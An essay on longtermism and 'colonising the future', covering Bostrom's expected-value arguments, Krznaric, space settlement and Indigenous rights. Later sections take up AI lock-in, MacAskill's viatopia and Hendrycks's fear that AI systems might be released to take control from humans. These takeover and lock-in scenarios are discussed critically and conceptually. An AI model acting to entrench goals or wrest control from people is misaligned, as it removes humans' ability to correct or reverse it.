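Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Such a cut would be worth even more than he said if there were 10^45 future people, but less than a ten-millionth of one life if there were 6.75 trillion, which is Krznaric's figure.

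Using a smaller number makes an enormous difference but doesn't remove the problem. Someone who reasoned this way from Krznaric's figure would still let a billion people die to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.015 percentage points. Krznaric avoids this conclusion because he uses his figure only to show that future people matter, and doesn't base any calculations on it.

Many longtermists also reject the most extreme conclusions of these calculations. In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, a magazine article about the dispute, Anders Sandberg, a former researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, says that longtermists argue constantly among themselves about extremism and the paradoxes of near-infinite value. He regards calculations about vast populations mainly as an academic exercise and would spread effort across several moral views in case one of them is wrong. This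 is sensible but hard to reconcile with the strong form of longtermism. Current Affairs quotes Greaves and MacAskill as writing that, when evaluating actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

There are also good reasons to distrust the sums. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10^36 from no chance at all, or be sure that a project meant to reduce a risk won't increase it by as much. Wenzlhuemer draws on another argument from the philosopher David Thorstad, who edited a book of essays on longtermism with Greaves. Thorstad argues that the huge payoffs depend on the risk of extinction being high now and falling to almost nothing soon. If the risk instead stays at 1% in every century, humanity can expect to survive another 99 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to 100. An extra century for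 billions of people would be well worth having, but it would contain far fewer than 10^45 lives.

### Keeping the future open

In answer to the charge of colonising by design, Sandberg says longtermists should avoid choosing how later people live. "We do not know what lives people may want to live," he says, so people today should prevent extinction, permanent totalitarianism and the lock-in of values. All three would take away later people's choices, extinction most clearly, because nobody would be left to choose.

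A decision to stay on Earth is a harder case. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers events that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Kessler points out that on the total view, a civilisation that never leaves the Earth is almost as great a loss as extinction. Suppose that the people of 2500 can settle the galaxy but decide not to. Anyone who wants to keep the future open should accept their decision, provided that their descendants can reverse it, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible must think it a terrible mistake and has a reason to arrange things now so that they can't make it. Doing that really would be colonising the future by design, and an appeal to openness doesn't excuse it.

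Krznaric and Bostrom may disagree less in practice than they seem to. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total happiness, should "focus all their efforts" on making it more likely that people will eventually colonise space. Since he asks only that this happen eventually, there is plenty of time to look after the Earth first, which is all Krznaric asks of the settlers of Mars.

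Sandberg also complains that critics attack the most extreme version of longtermism as if it were the whole idea. He would judge the view by what its supporters propose and do, as one would judge religion or environmentalism. Émile Torres, who worked among longtermists before turning against them in 2019, thinks that longtermist reasoning leads to the extreme version. Torres cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that states should be willing to attack data centres in countries that defy limits on AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Sandberg says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence.

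His test is the right one, but not everyone passes it. Wenzlhuemer notes that Bostrom argued in 2019 that global surveillance and preventive policing might be necessary if technology ever let individuals build weapons of mass destruction. Longtermists' spending looks much less extreme. According to Crary, it goes to research on AI and engineered pathogens, and to the movement's own institutes. An engineered plague would kill people alive today and cut off their descendants, so preventing one hardly sacrifices the present to the future. Crary could still fairly ask whether the same money would do more good against poverty or climate change.

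### Settling lifeless planets

Longtermists can answer the comparison between settling space and settling Australia by pointing out that, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives on the Moon or Mars, so settlers would dispossess no one. *Indigenous rights, peoples, and space exploration* (Neilson and Ćirković, 2021), a submission to the Canadian Space Agency, takes up this argument. Neilson is a Mi'kmaw astronomer, and Ćirković is a legal scholar who does not identify herself as Indigenous. They say that they do not speak for Indigenous peoples in general.

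Critics reply that calling space "empty" applies *terra nullius* to other planets. Many Indigenous peoples regard the Moon, planets and stars as kin, so for them a definition of life drawn from Western biology does not settle who or what settlers might wrong. Neilson and Ćirković add that in Canada, *terra nullius* harmed people, bison, wolves, salmon and the land itself. They argue that the Moon and Mars may have rights of their own, and point to New Zealand, where the law recognises the Whanganui River as a living entity and a committee that includes Māori representatives acts as its guardian.

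People who don't share this view of the planets will probably find the reply unpersuasive, since *terra nullius* was so plainly unjust in Australia because people lived there and owned the land. Krznaric apparently isn't persuaded either, because he would allow unlimited terraforming of Mars once the Earth is in order. But two of Neilson and Ćirković's other points don't depend on a view about kinship. The Earth could eventually recover from most mining, but the Moon probably never would, so the first miners would decide what it looks like for everyone who comes later. Bright satellites also already interfere with the night sky, on which much Indigenous knowledge depends. Kessler likewise cites research on Indigenous people who have lost land on Earth to space exploration.

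Settlement would also affect the settlers' own descendants. Krznaric recommended Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* to Mason. In it, a couple of thousand people set out for another world on a voyage of about two hundred years. The generations born on the way never agreed to go, and when the travellers arrive, they decide to turn back. Krznaric draws the lesson that people belong on the planet where they evolved. The voyage is also a fairly exact example of colonising by design, because the first crew chose a whole way of life for people who could not refuse it. All parents choose where their children are born, but children born on the ship, unlike those born on Earth, have nowhere else to go.

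## AI and the power to decide for later generations

Some longtermists think that advanced AI could leave everyone's descendants stuck with decisions made by an earlier generation, much as children born on a starship have to live with what the first crew decided.

Until now, anyone who wanted to control later generations has had to rely on other people. Dictators die, their heirs have their own ideas, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Even a constitution depends on judges who did not write it and who interpret it in light of their own times.

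AI could weaken all these limits. Software doesn't age and its owners can copy it exactly, so a system that enforces a set of goals today could in principle enforce the same goals in a thousand years. If such systems did the work of police, soldiers and civil servants, a small group could rule without needing many people to carry out its orders. The result would be lock-in, which means fixing values, institutions or a course of events so firmly that later people can't change them. The attempt might well fail, because the rulers would have to give the systems exactly the goals they intended and then protect them from rivals and faults for centuries.

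MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that how values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in could substantially change the long-term future. They disagree with Bostrom's view that longtermists should concentrate overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. They think this view assumes that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best available. But humanity could also survive and be left permanently with a mediocre future.

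Nobody has to seize power for this to happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill described people handing more and more of society to AI decision-makers with a lot of discretion. He said that a handful of companies currently decide what that discretion is like, and agreed with his interviewer that the decision comes down to a few people inside them. Each step could look minor, such as a bank letting a system approve its loans, but the total effect might be very hard to undo by the time most people noticed it.

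### Krznaric on AI

In *History for Tomorrow*, Krznaric (2024) looks to the history of business for help with AI, and the chapter "Keeping the Machines Under Control" compares AI's rise with that of capitalism. BlomCast's *Roman Krznaric*, the notes to a podcast interview, places capitalism's "first explosion" in seventeenth-century Amsterdam.

Amsterdam is an apt choice for someone who worries about colonisers, because the Dutch East India Company sold shares to the public there from 1602. The company could make treaties and wage war in Asia with the Dutch state's permission. In 1621 its forces conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. Investors who objected could sell their shares, but the Bandanese had no influence over the company. This is a good parallel for private firms whose decisions affect people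 who never dealt with them, but a poorer one for lock-in, because the company eventually went bankrupt.

Krznaric uses "AI" broadly enough to include the algorithms that recommend products. One of his examples is the often-repeated story that the American retailer Target inferred from a girl's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby products. Such harms fall on people alive now.

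Krznaric prefers social remedies to technical ones. In RNZ's *How you can use the past to navigate the present* (2024), a summary of a radio interview, he complains that people too often look to technology to solve problems such as climate change and "overzealous artificial intelligence". The political remedy he favours in the book is the citizens' assembly, which he wants to have real power instead of its usual advisory role. An assembly on AI would bring ordinary people into decisions that a few employees now make.

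In a largely admiring review, *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, the historian McPhee doubts that assemblies can do so much. He asks which questions suit a local assembly and which need an elected national body. AI seems to need a national body, since a town can hardly regulate a system that people use everywhere. McPhee also notes that Krznaric was deeply impressed by an Irish assembly on climate change and biodiversity and shared its radical conclusions, but had played a major role in briefing its members.

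Krznaric links AI to *tempus nullius* only indirectly. Speaking to Henderson, he mentioned threats from AI among the problems that people say need longer-term thinking, and he lists "technological risk" among the things that the living dump on the future. That makes AI a case of colonising by neglect, in which people build dangerous machines and leave their descendants to cope. Lock-in is a different wrong, because the people responsible might be thinking constantly about their descendants.

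### The future as North America

One self-described longtermist has been troubled by the resemblance to colonialism. The writer doesn't mention Krznaric but compares the future to North America as European colonists once saw it.

The writer argues that most people make little effort to influence events beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes, while longtermists give up some influence over the near future to gain more over a much later time. The people living then will mostly care about their own lives, and may find that strangers settled important matters long ago in ways they dislike. They will have had no say in the trade longtermists made. The writer thinks this would be unfair even if everyone were equally able to lock in outcomes, and adds that longtermists are far more able to do so than most people.

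European colonists likewise saw a vast and desirable resource that other people wanted to use differently but were too weak to keep. A colonist could sincerely believe that those people would be better off living his way, even though they would lose much of what they cared about. Krznaric's colonisers overlook the people of the future, and Kessler's longtermists see an empty space, but this colonist knows that other people have plans and overrules them.

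The writer uses a story about Columbus to argue that telling everyone what is coming does not answer the charge of colonising the future. Even if Columbus had met the native chiefs, announced that his people meant to subjugate theirs, given them a few rifles to copy, warned them about smallpox and allowed them 200 years to prepare, the conquest would still have been wrong.

That is surely right, but a warning is more useful when people can act on it. The writer thinks AI may leave only a few years or decades in which people can shape the future as easily as they can now. Someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 64 in 2070, so many of the people whose lives such a lock-in would govern are already alive. Unlike the people of 2200, they can say what they want, and they can vote, protest and refuse. They need a warning before they can consent to a lock-in, although a warning alone isn't consent. The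 non-identity problem doesn't arise for them, because they exist whatever anyone now decides.

The writer also considers giving up longtermism, but decides against it because less scrupulous people would then shape the future. Colonial governments reasoned similarly. In 1826, Britain sent a party to King George Sound, in what is now Western Australia, partly to keep the French out. Such fear of a worse rival may be justified, but it doesn't give anyone a right to the land.

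### Keeping every option open

The writer tentatively suggests that longtermists should aim above all to preserve the options of later generations, and that this should override plans based on anyone's particular idea of a good future. The difficulty with this aim is that some options are terrible. Sandberg makes a similar argument for avoiding lock-in.

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, but a later amendment could in theory bring it back. If the Thirteenth Amendment's drafters had owned an AI system that could enforce it forever, someone who wanted to keep every option open would have had to object, because the system would have taken away later people's option to own slaves.

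A defender of openness can answer that enslaved people have hardly any options, so banning slavery leaves people with more choice overall. This answer works less well for battery farming, which the writer would also like to end permanently, than it does for slavery. Before people can add up the options, they have to decide whether a hen's options count, which is a moral question.

The amendment also shows why making even a good ban permanent is risky. Its text allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Colorado's voters removed a similar exception from their state constitution in 2018, and several other states have since done the same. If a machine enforced the 1865 wording for ever, nobody could close the federal exception. The sensible compromise is probably to make such a ban very hard to weaken but fairly easy to extend, though someone would have to judge which changes extend it.

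Another problem, according to the writer, is that the proposal does not specify when the effort to preserve options should stop. People have often committed atrocities they thought acceptable, so no generation can be sure it is wise enough to settle the question. Humanity might go on deliberating for ever.

### Viatopia and its guardians

MacAskill has been working on how humanity could delay committing itself to a particular future without delaying for ever. He and Ord used to promote the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would be safe from calamity and would debate what a good life is before committing itself. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill presents this as one version of a more general idea. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible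 future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can tell that a good education will help.

MacAskill rejects the pursuit of utopia because the perfect societies that past generations imagined mostly look dreadful now, a reason Wenzlhuemer would accept. But he also thinks it would be a mistake just to fix urgent problems one by one. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at everything, would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to rank them. They might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

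His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, for a society to choose well, a wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. These structures should also be stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned".

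That last condition raises the question of who would design and guard the structures. Anyone strong enough to stop others from ending the reflection early could probably end it on their own terms.

MacAskill has compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a process for making decisions and left most decisions to later generations. But the delegates also barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. No woman, enslaved person or Native American was a delegate. The process they designed eventually produced the amendment that abolished slavery, but only after a civil war.

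Guardians could also steer the reflection without breaking any rules. The Irish assembly reached its own conclusions, but Krznaric had helped decide what its members heard. In a viatopia, AI systems might provide much of the information people hear. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the character of AI systems will affect how people start to reflect on big decisions, so the few employees who shape that character could influence what humanity concludes about the good life.

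The list isn't neutral either. Krznaric wants countries to stop pursuing GDP growth, and he might not agree that more material abundance helps every society.

MacAskill can fairly reply that refusing to design anything also has consequences, because markets and rivalry between states would then shape the future. Nearly everyone would want safety from catastrophe. His proposal is much less like colonisation than a plan for one ideal society would be. How much less depends on whether later people could dismiss the guardians without the guardians' consent, and he has not yet described a viatopia in enough detail to tell.

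### People who are already alive

Planning for superintelligence can also draw attention away from the AI that people already live with. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaigning group, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of debate. Their work covers election misinformation, discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the spread of data centres through European communities.

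They blame the neglect of such problems largely on expected value calculations, in which no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh endless future generations. They add that the probability in such a calculation is usually someone's opinion about an unprecedented event, whereas the chance of heads on a coin comes from repeated trials. This criticism is sound, but their evidence that funders have acted on these calculations is weaker. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they don't say how much anyone spent on present harms.

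Loi and colleagues also object on grounds of consent. If everyone treats AGI as inevitable, the public debate will be about how to align it with human values, and citizens will never get to say which AI systems they want or who should build them. Rapid progress doesn't weaken this point, because a government can still forbid something that companies are about to build.

They think near-term and long-term approaches will continue to conflict as long as longtermists rely on expected value. In practice, the two may be closer. Loi and colleagues suggest that violations of human rights could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone. MacAskill and Assadi also want longtermists to pay attention to institutions and the distribution of power. A law that made AI companies answer to parliaments would serve both approaches.

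The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks is more worried that some people in the industry would let humanity be replaced. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he attacks utilitarians for giving humans no special preference. If AI systems could get more pleasure than people from the same resources, the greatest total wellbeing might come from giving the machines nearly everything. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of resources, and he likens this to living in a terrarium. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that share would be 10 million stars, but humans would depend on the machines to let them keep it.

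Hendrycks's main fear is human extinction, but he also objects on grounds of consent. He argues that it would be undemocratic for a worldview that most people reject to guide the technology. He imagines that the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might call this vote a "lock-in", he says, and release AI systems that could take control. The example shows how someone could use the language of openness to justify overriding a democratic decision. But the vote would leave the future more open than a handover to AI, provided that later generations can vote again, because people probably could not take control back from machines more powerful than themselves.

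It is harder to tell how many people would do such a thing. Hendrycks quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is one person's guess. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence about influence concerns who shared a house with whom or married whom, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

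His remedies also have problems. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government should block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. That would let a government vet people by their philosophy and decide the values of a technology that might outlast it, which is another route to lock-in. He also recommends "Eigenism", a theory on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. It would protect humans from being replaced by strangers' machines, but it would probably also give less weight to people born centuries from now, which is close to Krznaric's complaint. It would also have let British settlers in Australia care less about the people whose land they took, because the settlers felt more connected to one another.
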